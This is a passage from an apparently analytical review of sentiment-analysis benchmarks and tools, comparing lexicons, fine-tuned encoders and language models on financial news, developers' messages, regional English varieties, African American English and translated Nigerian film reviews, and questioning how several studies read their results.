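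The new list's advantage was smaller outside annual reports. In a large archive of news stories about US companies, its proportion of negative words had a correlation of −0.044 with same-day stock returns, compared with −0.039 for the Harvard list.

Like the Harvard list, the general word-list program Diction appears to misclassify many words in company reports. Loughran and McDonald (2015), in *The Use of Word Lists in Textual Analysis*, tested it on a large sample of 10-Ks and estimate that about 83 per cent of the words it counts as optimistic and 70 per cent of those it counts as pessimistic are probably misclassified. Diction counts "security", "power" and "authority" as optimistic, and "not" and "no" make up over 45 per cent of its pessimistic count.

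### Language models on financial news

The usual test of sentence-level financial sentiment is the Financial PhraseBank, about 4,800 sentences from financial news. Five to eight people with knowledge of finance labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative by how they expected the share price to react. Bisharat and Hean (2026), in *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI*, tested 13 tools on the 2,264 sentences that all the labellers agreed on. The table shows some of the results in per cent.

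| Tool | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | F1 for "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | 57.1 | 48.7 | 27.8 |
| Loughran and McDonald's lists | 64.3 | 51.2 | 32.1 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 82.3 | 81.8 | 82.8 |
| FinBERT-Tone | 91.7 | 89.7 | 90.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 (3 billion parameters) | 92.1 | 90.7 | 91.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93.6 | 93.3 | 94.3 |

About 61 per cent of these sentences are neutral, so always answering "neutral" would have beaten VADER on accuracy. The finance word lists did only slightly better than VADER, partly because they are designed for long documents. In the 10-Ks, the positive and negative words together make up about 2.1 per cent of the text, so a typical filing of 20,000 words contains hundreds of them. At the same rate, a 20-word sentence would contain none about 65 per cent of the time and would then be scored as neutral whatever it reported.

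The large language models had no labelled examples, yet Qwen 2.5, a small open model, matched FinBERT-Tone, an encoder fine-tuned on 10,000 sentences from analysts' reports. Several other finance models scored 97 per cent or more, but their developers had trained at least three of them on sentences from this collection. The large language models' training data may also have included some of the sentences, because the collection has been public since 2014.

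Sentences that all labellers agree on are also easier to classify. Vamvourellis and Mehta (2025), in *Reasoning or Overthinking*, tested models on the whole collection and split the results by how many labellers chose the majority label. The last two columns give macro-F1.

| Labellers who agreed | Sentences | FinBERT-Tone | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,262 | 0.897 | 0.895 |
| 75–99% | 1,191 | 0.736 | 0.727 |
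| 66–74% | 765 | 0.566 | 0.677 |
| 50–65% | 627 | 0.436 | 0.561 |

Fewer than half of the sentences are in the top row. Uncertain labels reduce every tool's score in the lower rows, but they explain only part of the decline, because FinBERT-Tone also fell further behind GPT-4o as agreement dropped.

Vamvourellis and Mehta also found that the models did worse when asked to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.1's score on the unanimously labelled sentences fell from 0.890 to 0.799. They suggest that the labellers judged quickly and by intuition, which a direct answer imitates better than long deliberation.

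F1 scores are much lower when labels come from price movements rather than human judgements. In *Can News Predict the Market?*, Karaoglu and Gowda (2026) list earlier results of 0.96 for GPT-4 and 0.84 for GPT-4o on the PhraseBank, but 0.62 for ChatGPT on news labelled by price movements. Their own system used news about 20 US companies to predict whether each share would rise, fall or stay about level, and did not outperform simple baselines. Bisharat and Hean likewise found no significant link between any model's sentiment scores and the next day's share returns after 221 earnings announcements. For several models, the scores did rise with the earnings surprise, the gap between a company's profit and analysts' forecasts. Close agreement with human labels is therefore little help in forecasting prices, though it may be enough for studying the tone of the news.

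### Tools built for developers' messages

Software developers discuss their work in code reviews, on bug trackers such as Jira and on question sites such as Stack Overflow. Researchers analyse these messages to learn how teams feel and what users think of a program. Here too, ordinary words have technical meanings, so "Kill the child process and ignore the fatal error" is a routine instruction.

General tools such as SentiStrength therefore did badly on developers' text in early studies, so researchers built specialized ones. In 2018, Islam and Zibran tested three of these on three collections in *A Comparison of Software Engineering Domain Specific Sentiment Analysis Tools*. SentiStrength-SE, their own tool, adapts a lexicon tool to software. Senti4SD is a trained classifier. EmoTxt detects six emotions, which Islam and Zibran converted to polarity. The table gives macro-F1 in per cent.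 The code reviews have only two labels, negative and non-negative.

| Tool | Jira comments | Stack Overflow posts | Code reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentiStrength-SE | 78 | 79 | 64 |
| Senti4SD | 63 | 96 | 62 |
| EmoTxt | 62 | 78 | 60 |

SentiStrength-SE scored highest of the tools on the Jira comments its makers had used when they released it, and Senti4SD scored highest on the Stack Overflow posts its makers had collected. Senti4SD scored 96 per cent on Stack Overflow, though some of that may come from posts it had already seen in training. Its score was 33 points lower on Jira, where it was 15 points behind SentiStrength-SE. SentiStrength-SE scored no lower on Stack Overflow than on Jira, but it was 17 points behind Senti4SD there.

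None of the three tools' developers had used the code reviews, so that column is the fairest test of how the tools perform on a new site. SentiStrength-SE found 35 per cent of the negative comments in the code reviews, Senti4SD 29 per cent and EmoTxt 25 per cent.

These errors also distort totals. The table shows how many texts each tool labels negative for every 100 that are truly negative, calculated by dividing the tool's recall by its precision and multiplying by 100.

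| Tool | Jira comments | Stack Overflow posts | Code reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentiStrength-SE | 110 | 106 | 69 |
| Senti4SD | 76 | 103 | 52 |
| EmoTxt | 180 | 148 | 29 |

Using EmoTxt to compare the mood on Jira with the mood in code reviews would overstate the ratio of negative comments about sixfold. The tools also agreed little with one another on the Jira comments, where Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two labellers, was only about 0.1 for each of the three labels.

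The tools did not transfer well between collections despite the shared trade vocabulary, and differences between the collections help to explain why. About 66 per cent of the Jira comments are neutral, compared with 38 per cent of the Stack Overflow posts, so a classifier trained on one learns the wrong proportion of neutral text for the other. The proportion of technical text also varies. The labelling differed too. People marked the Jira comments with emotions such as joy and anger, which researchers later converted to polarity, while the Stack Overflow labellers chose a polarity directly. The published version of the code review collection merges positive and neutral comments.

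### Zero-shot models on seven software collections

If every site needs its own labelled texts, a method that needs none would be valuable. Alfayez and Binkhonain (2026), in *Sentiment analysis for software engineering*, tested four zero-shot techniques on seven collections:

- An embedding model turns the text and the wording of each label into lists of numbers and picks the label whose list points in the most similar direction, measured by the cosine of the angle between them.
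- A natural language inference model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, receives the text and a statement containing each label. The label that follows most probably wins.
- TARS (task-aware representation of sentences) attaches each label to the text, answers yes or no, and picks the label with the most confident yes.
- A generative model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, receives an instruction to choose a label.

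The wording of the labels is part of the method. Alfayez and Binkhonain compared the plain word "positive" with phrases they wrote themselves, such as "An app review with positive sentiment", and with lists of words ChatGPT suggested. They changed only this wording, not the human labels on the texts.

The best combination paired vectors from Twitter-roBERTa, the encoder fine-tuned on labelled tweets, with the phrase "with positive sentiment". The table compares it with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which used a phrase that also named emotions, and with five encoders fine-tuned on 80 per cent of each collection. The figures are macro-F1 scores on test texts.

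| Collection | Test texts | Twitter-roBERTa, zero-shot | GPT-3.5 Turbo, zero-shot | Five fine-tuned encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions on programming interfaces | 452 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.72–0.82 |
| Code reviews (Gerrit) | 160 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.76–0.82 |
| GitHub comments | 713 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.92–0.94 |
| Developer chat (Gitter) | 21 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.38–0.84 |
| App reviews (Google Play) | 35 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.43–0.58 |
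| Jira comments | 93 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Stack Overflow posts | 443 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.88–0.91 |

Alfayez and Binkhonain conclude that zero-shot methods can match fine-tuned models, and their statistical test ranks the best Twitter-roBERTa combination in the top group with two fine-tuned encoders. That ranking appears to give each collection equal weight, so 21 chat messages count as much as 713 GitHub comments. Twitter-roBERTa made 421 errors over all 1,917 test texts, compared with 193 for the fine-tuned BERT.

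The zero-shot methods did best where there was little training data. The fine-tuned encoders had only about 160 chat messages to learn from. The app reviews are too few for a firm conclusion, because the test set contains only two or three neutral reviews, which determine a third of the macro-F1 score. In an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues, which Alfayez and Binkhonain cite, zero-shot models reached 0.98 on a sample from the same app reviews.

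Twitter-roBERTa correctly classified 67 per cent of the test sentences from a collection of Stack Overflow opinions about programming interfaces. About 69 per cent of the collection is neutral, so labelling every sentence "neutral" would have done slightly better. The fine-tuned BERT correctly classified 89 per cent.

Label wording made a large difference on the code reviews. With the plain labels, Twitter-roBERTa, a general model, reached a macro-F1 of 0.43 on the whole collection, the same score a program gets by labelling everything non-negative. With the longer phrase it reached 0.74, well above the 0.60 to 0.64 that the three tools built for software text scored on comments from the same source in 2018.

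A user without labelled texts does not know the right wording. Alfayez and Binkhonain tried 18 models with seven wordings, or 126 combinations, and chose the best ones using human labels from collections that included the test texts. A user who entered "positive", "negative" and "neutral" would have got 0.61 on the GitHub test comments, not 0.79. Spending an afternoon labelling a small sample and trying several wordings on it would be sensible.

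The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo are less reliable. With the plain labels, it scored 0.73 on all the GitHub comments but 0.46 on the test set, which contains a tenth of them. That gap is much larger than chance would produce with 713 texts. Alfayez and Binkhonain chose the model in May 2024 for its efficiency and cost, and it is now several generations old.

Other tests on developers' messages had similar results for models of that period. Zhang and colleagues found that open models such as Llama 2 beat fine-tuned encoders where labelled data were scarce or unbalanced, but lost to them where data were plentiful and balanced. *Large Language Models in Software Documentation and Modeling* (2026), a literature review, mentions a test in which BERT-based encoders outperformed zero-shot language models at detecting developers' emotions. Current models would probably do better, as they do on financial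 sentences, but some errors come from labelling rules that a stronger model cannot infer.

### Polar facts and uncertain labels

Alfayez and Binkhonain examined the 68 test texts that all nine of their selected zero-shot combinations got wrong. They separately sorted the errors by cause, with a kappa of 0.71, and settled their differences by discussion. The last column gives the number of these texts that all five fine-tuned encoders also got wrong.

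| Cause | Missed by all zero-shot combinations | Also missed by all fine-tuned encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective labelling | 41 | 14 |
| Polar facts | 15 | 1 |
| Polite phrases such as "Thanks!" | 6 | 3 |
| Irony and other figurative language | 3 | 1 |
| Reports of other people's opinions | 3 | 0 |

Some errors involve subjective labelling, where people disagree about the emotion in a text, so the "error" may be a matter of opinion. Others involve polar facts, which are neutral statements of something good or bad, such as "this doesn't work". The labellers marked such comments as neutral when the writer showed no feeling, but the zero-shot models classified them as negative.

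At least one fine-tuned encoder gave the right label for 14 of the 15 polar facts. Training on a site's own texts can evidently teach a model that a plain report of a failure counts as neutral on that site. It helps less with subjective labels, where there may be no consistent rule to learn.

The financial labellers followed nearly the opposite rule. They judged a sentence by its likely effect on the share price, so "Operating profit fell by a third" counts as negative, however calmly the journalist reports it. Even if both tools had learned their training data correctly, one trained on the PhraseBank would tend to label "The build fails on Windows" negative, and one trained on developers' messages would tend to label the profit sentence neutral.

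The rule also seems to vary within software. When Alfayez and Binkhonain replaced the words "positive" and "negative" in GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels with emotions such as joy and anger, its macro-F1 on the GitHub comments rose from 0.73 to 0.83. The same change lowered it from 0.52 to 0.38 on the opinions about programming interfaces, probably because a developer who calls a library fast and well documented is praising it without expressing joy.

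## Australian, British and Indian English

Regional varieties of English share most of their words but differ in slang, grammar, and the local people and events that writers mention. In *BESSTIE*, Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2024) built a collection of Australian, Indian and British texts to test how well language models detect sentiment and sarcasm in each variety. They class Australian and British English as inner-circle varieties, which people speak as a first language, and Indian English as an outer-circle variety, whose speakers use two or more languages.

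### Choosing and labelling the texts

The researchers collected Google reviews of places in Australian, Indian and British cities. They left out tourist attractions to avoid reviews by visitors, and kept only reviews with two or four stars. They also collected Reddit comments from forums that native speakers had chosen, such as "melbourne", "IndiaSpeaks" and "GreatBritishMemes". The table describes the texts that remained after labelling.

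| | Texts | Positive (%) | Sarcastic (%) | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian reviews | 1,346 | 73 | 7 | 64 |
| Indian reviews | 2,342 | 75 | 1 | 44 |
| British reviews | 2,582 | 75 | 0 | 72 |
| Australian Reddit comments | 2,505 | 32 | 42 | 52 |
| Indian Reddit comments | 2,395 | 25 | 13 | 27 |
| British Reddit comments | 1,432 | 12 | 22 | 38 |

A review of a shop in Mumbai may not be in Indian English, so an Indian and a British annotator guessed which variety of English each of 300 texts was in. Cohen's kappa between the guesses and the actual country was 0.41 for the Indian annotator and 0.34 for the British one, and 0.26 between the two annotators. They agreed most often on Indian texts and had trouble telling Australian from British ones.

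The researchers also trained a classifier on transcripts of Australian and Indian speech to tell inner-circle English from Indian English. Its F-score was at least 0.90 on every part of the collection except the Indian Reddit comments, where it was 0.69. Some of those comments mix Hindi and English.

Srirag and colleagues conclude that the collection represents the three varieties well. But the low kappas also suggest that many of the texts contain little that marks them as Australian, British or Indian. Such texts contain little unfamiliar language for a sentiment tool to misclassify.

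One annotator per country labelled the texts as positive or negative and as sarcastic or not, and discarded those without a clear polarity. Two of these annotators were also authors of the study. A second person relabelled 50 texts from each country. Agreement between the two, measured by kappa, was 0.61 for Australian sentiment, 0.65 for Indian and 0.79 for British. For sarcasm it was 0.47, 0.51 and 0.63, in the same order. With only 50 texts per country, each figure is uncertain by about 0.2 either way, so the differences between countries could be due to chance.

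### Scores within each country

The nine models were six encoders and three large language models from 2024, with 22 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each model on labelled texts from one country and tested it on other texts from the same country. The table gives the average macro-F1.

| | Australian | Indian | British |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Google reviews | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
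| Sentiment, Reddit comments | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Sarcasm, Reddit comments | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

These scores all come from models trained and tested on the same variety of English, so the low Indian scores suggest that the Indian reviews are harder to classify, not that accuracy was lost in transfer. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) cites the collection as evidence of "degraded transfer" from inner-circle to outer-circle English, although the model that scored 0.64 was trained on Indian reviews.

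The largest model, Qwen 2.5, lowers the review averages. It averaged 0.45 across the three countries, while the other eight models averaged 0.86. A program that always answered "positive" would score about 0.43, so Qwen's fine-tuning probably failed in at least one country. But Qwen's low score cannot explain why the models did worse on Indian reviews. Even if Qwen had scored zero on them, the other eight models would have averaged only 0.72, about 0.20 below their average for the other two countries.

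Qwen's result undermines another of the study's conclusions. Srirag and colleagues report that models pre-trained only on English scored slightly higher than multilingual ones (0.72 against 0.71), and infer that pre-training on many languages does not help with varieties of one language. But Qwen is one of the multilingual models, and if it had matched the other models on reviews, the multilingual average would have been 0.74, above the English-only average of 0.72.

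Differences in how common sarcasm is could by themselves explain the lower sarcasm-detection scores on Indian comments. With the shares of sarcastic comments in this collection, a classifier that recognised 60 per cent of sarcastic comments in every country and wrongly flagged 35 per cent of the others would have a macro-F1 of 0.62 on Australian comments, 0.53 on Indian and 0.58 on British. These scores are close to the averages in the table. Sarcasm is rare in the Indian comments, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the comments flagged there.

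### Two-star and four-star reviews

The positive share hardly differs between the three sets of reviews, so something else must explain the low Indian score there. Scores depend heavily on which reviews are used. Before building the collection, Srirag and colleagues used star ratings as labels and trained DistilBERT, a small encoder, on reviews with one or five stars. It reached an average macro-F1 of 0.96, but only 0.79 on reviews with two or four stars. They kept the two- and four-star reviews because these contain more nuance.

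*Experiences from Creating a Benchmark for Sentiment Classification for Varieties of English* (Srirag, Painter and colleagues, 2024) reports a pilot study that also included an American baseline, using reviews from New York City. The researchers trained three encoders on each country's reviews and tested them on other reviews from the same country. The table gives the average macro-F1 in per cent. The last column comes from a test that used only the longest three quarters of the reviews.

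| | One and five stars | Two and four stars | Drop | Two and four stars, without short reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 93.5 | 86.5 | 7.0 | 86.3 |
| British | 96.9 | 84.2 | 12.7 | 85.2 |
| Australian | 97.2 | 81.8 | 15.4 | 87.3 |
| Indian | 95.0 | 75.6 | 19.4 | 82.0 |

On clearly positive or negative reviews, the models did slightly better on Indian English than on American English. They did worse on Indian English only for two-star and four-star reviews, and much of that gap has little to do with dialect. Leaving out the short reviews narrowed the gap between the American and Indian scores from 11 points to 4.

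Two-star reviews also make up 15 per cent of the Indian set and 32 per cent of the American one. A model that classified 90 per cent of each class correctly would have a macro-F1 of about 89 per cent with the American mix and 84 per cent with the Indian one, a 5-point difference that would account for the whole remaining gap.

The pilot gives little reason to expect the 30-point gap between Australian and Indian reviews in the final collection. In its DistilBERT test, which used star ratings as labels, the scores on two-star and four-star reviews were 0.79 for Australia and 0.76 for India. In the final collection, with labels from annotators and scores averaged over nine models, they were 0.94 and 0.64.

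The two tests used different models, but the labelling may also have contributed to the difference in scores. Reviews that mix praise and complaint are harder to classify, so an annotator who discards them leaves an easier test set than one who keeps them. Because each country had its own annotator, the scores do not distinguish the effect of the variety of English from the effect of the annotator's habits.

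### Moving a model between countries

Srirag and colleagues also tested models across countries, and discuss the results for Mistral, the best of the nine. Even without fine-tuning, it scored high on Australian and British sentiment. Fine-tuning it on one country's texts improved its score for that country. Its sentiment scores for the other two countries stayed fairly stable, but its sarcasm scores for them fell.

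Changing the type of text seems to have hurt sentiment classification more than changing the country. Mistral fine-tuned on reviews did worse on Reddit comments from the same country than Mistral with no fine-tuning, and the same was true in reverse. A company analysing Indian customer reviews would probably gain more from labelled British reviews than from labelled Indian forum comments.

For each country and task, the researchers also examined up to 30 texts that Mistral had misclassified and counted features that might have caused the errors.

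| | Misread texts | Dialect features | Local colloquial expressions | Missing context | Mixed languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 70 | 9 | 28 | 6 | – |
| Indian | 90 | 97 | 33 | 3 | 8 |
| British | 53 | 7 | 15 | 5 | – |

The 97 dialect features in Indian texts include 35 missing articles ("Kamal is playing cameo role"), 22 dropped pronouns, 18 missing forms of "be", 12 cases of unusual word order and 10 uses of "very" such as "quantity is very very less". Srirag and colleagues take the high count as a sign that regional variation makes Indian texts harder for the model.

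However, they looked only at misread texts. If the Indian texts that Mistral read correctly also contain about one such feature each, the features do not explain the errors. A missing article also doesn't indicate the writer's opinion. Colloquial expressions are a more plausible cause, and they were about as common in misread Australian texts as in misread Indian ones. Mixed language is another, as in "Bridge chori ho jaaega" ("the bridge will get stolen"), but only 8 of the 90 misread Indian texts contained any.

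Newer models do well on the sentiment labels without special training. *DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models from 2024 and 2025 on the collection. Before any adaptation, the models scored 85 to 87 per cent on sentiment and 34 to 38 per cent on sarcasm.

The researchers then continued the models' pre-training on about 20 million tokens (words or word fragments) from a version of the International Corpus of English that covers 18 varieties. Qwen3 rose from 86.1 to 89.9 per cent on sentiment and from 37.5 to 42.8 on sarcasm. Llama 3.1 stayed level on sentiment and fell slightly on sarcasm. Gemma 3 fell from 85.2 to 82.2 on sentiment and from 34.4 to 12.5 on sarcasm. More pre-training on regional English is therefore not a dependable remedy, at least in this form. The corpus consists mostly of formal and semi-formal texts, such as legal proceedings and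 scripted broadcasts, which are very different from Reddit comments.

### Sarcasm and local knowledge

Sarcasm matters for sentiment analysis because it often reverses the literal polarity. The Indian annotator labelled the comment "Coz we all have free internet." as sarcastic and negative, although it contains no negative word. To recognise the sarcasm, a reader needs to know whether people in the writer's country have free internet.

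In *Nek Minit*, Singh, Srirag and Joshi (2025) asked two small language models to detect and explain the sarcasm in 150 Australian and 150 Indian texts from Srirag and colleagues' collection, and in 150 American texts from another collection. The models could label each text sarcastic, not sarcastic or in need of more context. The table shows how often the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 recognised the sarcasm.

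| Prompt | American | Australian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Instruction that names the region | – | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Model can search the web | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Five-step reasoning | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Naming the text's origin barely helped. Web search helped a lot with the Indian texts but little with the Australian ones. With the plain instruction, Gemma responded to 43 Indian texts with a request for more context and wrongly labelled 18 others as not sarcastic. Search cut the requests to 4, but the number of wrong labels stayed at 18. On the Australian texts, Gemma had requested context only 9 times and wrongly labelled 36 texts as not sarcastic, and that number stayed the same with search. These errors suggest that search helps when a model responds that it needs more information, but not when it reads a sarcastic remark literally.

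The five-step prompt asks the model to work out the situation, separate what the writer means from what the writer pretends to believe, form a first judgement, check it, and revise it. It gave the best results in all three countries. But every text in the test was sarcastic, so a model that called everything sarcastic would also score 1.00. The longer prompt may have improved the model's understanding, or it may only have made the model more likely to label texts sarcastic. Including sincere texts in the test would show which.

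The comparison with American English is also uncertain. The American texts come from a different collection and average 19 words, compared with 48 for the Australian texts and 14 for the Indian ones, so the kind of text differs as well as the country.

Training on English sarcasm transfers only partly to text that mixes Hindi and English. In *Small Wins Big* (2026), a model fine-tuned on English sarcasm data reached 64.5 per cent accuracy on such text, compared with 53.9 per cent for one fine-tuned on English sentiment data. Fine-tuning on mixed-language sarcasm gave considerably better results. Switching languages can also mark a remark as sarcastic, as with the switch from Standard English into Nigerian Pidgin in Nigeria, according to *The Register Gap* (2026).

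### Slang

An Australian may call a meat pie a "maggot bag", and a sentiment tool that takes the phrase literally could classify praise for a bakery as a complaint. A tool could also miss the insult in saying that someone has "a kangaroo loose in the top paddock", which means they are not very bright, because none of the words expresses criticism.

Dilsiz, Srirag and Joshi (2026), in *Far Out*, tested seven small models on 313 Australian and 64 Indian slang phrases. They took definitions and examples from Urban Dictionary, where users define slang, and one native speaker of each variety removed irrelevant or wrong entries. They also had a large language model write new scenes in which each phrase would occur. Then they replaced the phrase with a blank and asked the models to fill it.

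When the models had to supply the missing phrase themselves, they were right 2 per cent of the time, or 4 per cent when the prompt asked for slang from the right country. When they could choose from four phrases, they were right on average 44 per cent of the time for Australian slang and 54 per cent for Indian slang, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The best model, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, chose correctly 59 per cent of the time for Australian slang and 80 per cent for Indian slang in the newly written scenes.

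Indian English was the easier variety in this test, in contrast to the sentiment results. Dilsiz and colleagues suggest that the models' training data contained more of the Indian phrases. Some Indian phrases may also be easier to work out. "Prepone", meaning to move an event to an earlier time, is clearly the opposite of "postpone", while nothing in "maggot bag" suggests a pie. The sample of 64 Indian phrases is small, and one person per country decided which phrases to keep.

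Filling a blank is also harder than judging sentiment, because a model can miss the exact phrase and still identify the writer's attitude. For "absolute unit", which describes a very large person, one model wrote "behemoth", an error that would hardly change the sentence's polarity. For "bogan", an unsophisticated person from a working-class background, it wrote "heavy metal band", which would lose the insult. Of the 120 worst answers the researchers examined, 38 were incoherent or unrelated to the context, and half of those were for Australian phrases from Urban Dictionary. Most of the others captured part of the meaning but missed the local expression.

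### The same text in two varieties

Indian and Australian reviews differ in subject, length and annotator as well as language, so a gap in accuracy between them could have several causes. Rewriting one text in another variety of English keeps the content and the correct label the same, so any difference in accuracy must come from the wording.

*VALUE* (2022) uses 11 rules to rewrite seven standard language-understanding tests from Standard American English into African American English, which nearly 33 million people in the United States speak. Native speakers checked the results. In Painter and colleagues' study, three models scored 53 to 68 per cent on the original tests and 10 to 12 points lower on the rewritten ones. These averages combine several tasks, so they do not show the loss for sentiment alone.

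*AAVENUE* (2024) used GPT-4o-mini instead of fixed rules to translate five tests into African American Vernacular English, including one on classifying the sentiment of sentences from film reviews. The language models it evaluated were consistently more accurate on the Standard American English versions across the main tasks.

Srirag and colleagues object that such synthetic texts do not represent a variety faithfully, because a variety also has its own spelling, vocabulary and cultural references. Rule-based rewriting can therefore miss the slang and local allusions that cause errors on real texts. The rules may also produce sentences that no speaker would write, in which case a model may fail because the sentences are unnatural and not because they are African American English. Rewritten texts are good evidence that wording alone can lower accuracy, but weaker evidence of how much accuracy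 drops on real messages.

A small study by Agbeleoba, *Cultural Identity and Technological Representation in Nigerian News Casting*, applied the same idea to Nigerian English, the variety used in the country's news broadcasts. Agbeleoba gave GPT-4 four news texts, each in a Standard English and a Nigerian English version. GPT-4 was less confident in its sentiment labels for the Nigerian versions. It also rated them as less professional, treated local expressions as errors, and failed to recognise some names familiar in Nigeria.

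Lower confidence does not mean a wrong label, however, and four pairs of texts are too few to measure a loss of accuracy. Even if the Nigerian version had scored lower in all four pairs, this would happen by chance one time in sixteen. The study is better evidence that GPT-4 treats Nigerian English as faulty than it is of errors in sentiment analysis.

### African American English

In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) tested three off-the-shelf sentiment tools on texts with African American English expressions. VADER and TextBlob rely on lexicons, while Flair is a trained model. On a scale from −1 to 1, Flair gave 0.98 to a sentence about friends who are always on the porch and never in the house, and −0.73 to a version with African American spellings and a reclaimed slur in place of "friends". TextBlob scored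 "You're white" at 0 and "You're black" at −0.17, presumably because its lexicon treats "black" as mildly negative.

VADER gave both of these pairs a negativity score of zero. Resende and colleagues conclude that lexicon tools are less biased than trained models because their hand-written rules do not account for African American English. This makes the tools more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate.

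The researchers then counted expressions from a dictionary of African American English in tweets, YouTube film reviews and interviews, and tested whether texts with more of them received more negative scores. They controlled for grammar and for categories of words such as swearing. VADER's scores became slightly more negative as the count rose in tweets and YouTube reviews. Flair's scores showed no significant effect in tweets but a clear one in the interviews.

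Nobody labelled the study's texts for sentiment, so a lower score could be an error or a correct reading of a more negative text. The dictionary also seems to be a poor marker of the dialect in speech. It matched about 0.96 expressions per sentence in interviews with African Americans and 0.97 in interviews with white speakers from Ohio, so the effect in Flair's scores may have little to do with African American English.

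In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected human labels for emotions rather than polarity. They took 875 tweets from the Los Angeles area, half of which had many features of African American English, such as "be" for habitual actions ("I be out every Friday"). Only African American speakers of the dialect determined the labels for that half, while all the annotators labelled the rest.

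SpanEmo, a widely used emotion model, wrongly detected anger in 25 per cent of the non-angry tweets in General American English and in 60 per cent of those in African American English. Other models, including GPT models, also had false anger rates more than twice as high on African American English. The result is more convincing because dialect speakers labelled the tweets. They identified more of every emotion except disgust than outsiders did, so their labels would tend to reduce the number of false alarms.

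Profanity affected the labels from the models and from annotators outside the community more than it affected those from dialect speakers. Some of this profanity is ordinary in the dialect, such as "ass" in "some random-ass bar", where it only adds emphasis. Because the outside annotators and the models erred in the same direction, using the outsiders' labels would have hidden part of the problem.

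Unequal false alarm rates distort comparisons between places, just as unequal true positive rates do. For example, a tool might detect 80 per cent of angry tweets in two neighbourhoods where 10 per cent of tweets are angry. If it also mislabelled 25 per cent of the other tweets as angry in one neighbourhood and 60 per cent in the other, it would report anger in about 31 and 62 per cent of all tweets. Dorn and colleagues found that Los Angeles neighbourhoods with larger shares of African American residents had higher predictions of anger (correlation 0.27) and lower predictions of joy (correlation −0.10).

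## Nigerian film reviews and tweets in African languages

When a tool built on American film reviews is used on a Hausa review of a Nigerian film, both the language and the subject are new. The tool's score alone does not show how much accuracy is lost to each change. *NollySenti* (Shode, Adelani and colleagues, 2023) introduces a collection that separates the two effects.

Nollywood, the Nigerian film industry, is the second largest in the world by yearly output, but Shode and colleagues found online reviews of its films only in English. They collected 1,900 of these reviews and counted ratings of 7 to 10 as positive and 0 to 4 as negative. Professionals then translated 1,010 of them, at about $450 per language, into Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based creole that more than 100 million people speak, mostly as a second language. Shode and colleagues later added 490 reviews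 in Yoruba.

The 500 test reviews are the same in every language, and half of them are positive. So if a model scores higher in Igbo than in Yoruba, the films and the labels cannot explain the difference.

### Routes to a classifier without local labels

The researchers fine-tuned AfriBERTa, an encoder pre-trained on 11 African languages, including these four, but not on English. The table shows its accuracy in per cent on the 500 test reviews. IMDB refers to 25,000 English reviews, mainly of Hollywood films.

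| Training texts | Hausa | Igbo | Pidgin | Yoruba | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets in the target language | 76.7 | 78.4 | 74.1 | 66.0 | 73.8 |
| IMDB reviews in English | 71.3 | 71.2 | 84.0 | 66.4 | 73.2 |
| 1,300 Nollywood reviews in English | 80.2 | 78.9 | 86.2 | 72.8 | 79.5 |
| 410 Nollywood reviews, machine-translated | 84.0 | 86.3 | 81.2 | 83.0 | 83.6 |
| 1,300 Nollywood reviews, machine-translated | 88.3 | 86.5 | 87.0 | 84.0 | 86.4 |
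| IMDB reviews, machine-translated | 86.8 | 83.8 | 86.8 | 82.0 | 84.9 |
| Own model (human translations) | 87.2 | 88.4 | 88.3 | 90.9 | 88.7 |

Training a model on tweets in the target language changes only the domain, and the average transfer loss is 14.9 points. Training on English Nollywood reviews changes only the language, and the loss is 9.2 points. The change of domain caused the larger loss in all four languages, though the two losses were almost equal in Igbo. In Pidgin, the change of language caused a loss of 2 points and the change of domain a loss of 14. Some of the loss from tweets may come from the labels, because the tweets include neutral examples and the reviews do not.

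Yoruba has the largest losses, partly because its own model was trained on 900 reviews and the others on 410. When trained on 410, the Yoruba model scored 85.9 per cent, and using that score would reduce each Yoruba loss by 5 points. Each score in the table has a margin of error of about 3 points.

Training on the English Nollywood reviews gave results 6.3 points better than training on the IMDB reviews, even though there were far fewer Nollywood reviews. Shode and colleagues suggest that the gap comes from differences in writing style and in the vocabulary of American and Nigerian English. For example, one negative review calls a film typical of "Idumota", a district of Lagos, which gives little information to a model trained on Hollywood reviews.

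That explanation is incomplete, because machine-translating both sets into the target language cut the gap to 1.6 points. The difference between the two film industries seems to matter mainly when the model must also transfer from English to another language. English Nollywood reviews contain Nigerian names and words that also occur in the translated test reviews, which may help the model connect the languages.

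Machine-translating the training reviews worked best overall. Training on just 410 translated reviews beat training on 1,300 English ones by 4 points on average, and translating all 1,300 added almost 3 more. The exception was Pidgin, where 410 translated reviews did 5 points worse than the English originals and 1,300 did about as well. Pidgin is close enough to English that translation could help little, and its translation model was trained on religious texts and news.

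Imperfect translation also lowers performance. With 410 training reviews in each language, human translations gave an average of about 87.5 per cent and machine translations 83.6. A user would gain those 3.8 points by paying translators for a few hundred reviews.

The figures for transfer from English are probably optimistic for texts originally written in these languages, because the translated reviews keep English ways of praising and complaining. AfriBERTa's lack of English pre-training has the opposite effect, so the 9-point language loss is a rough estimate.

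### What machine translation keeps and loses

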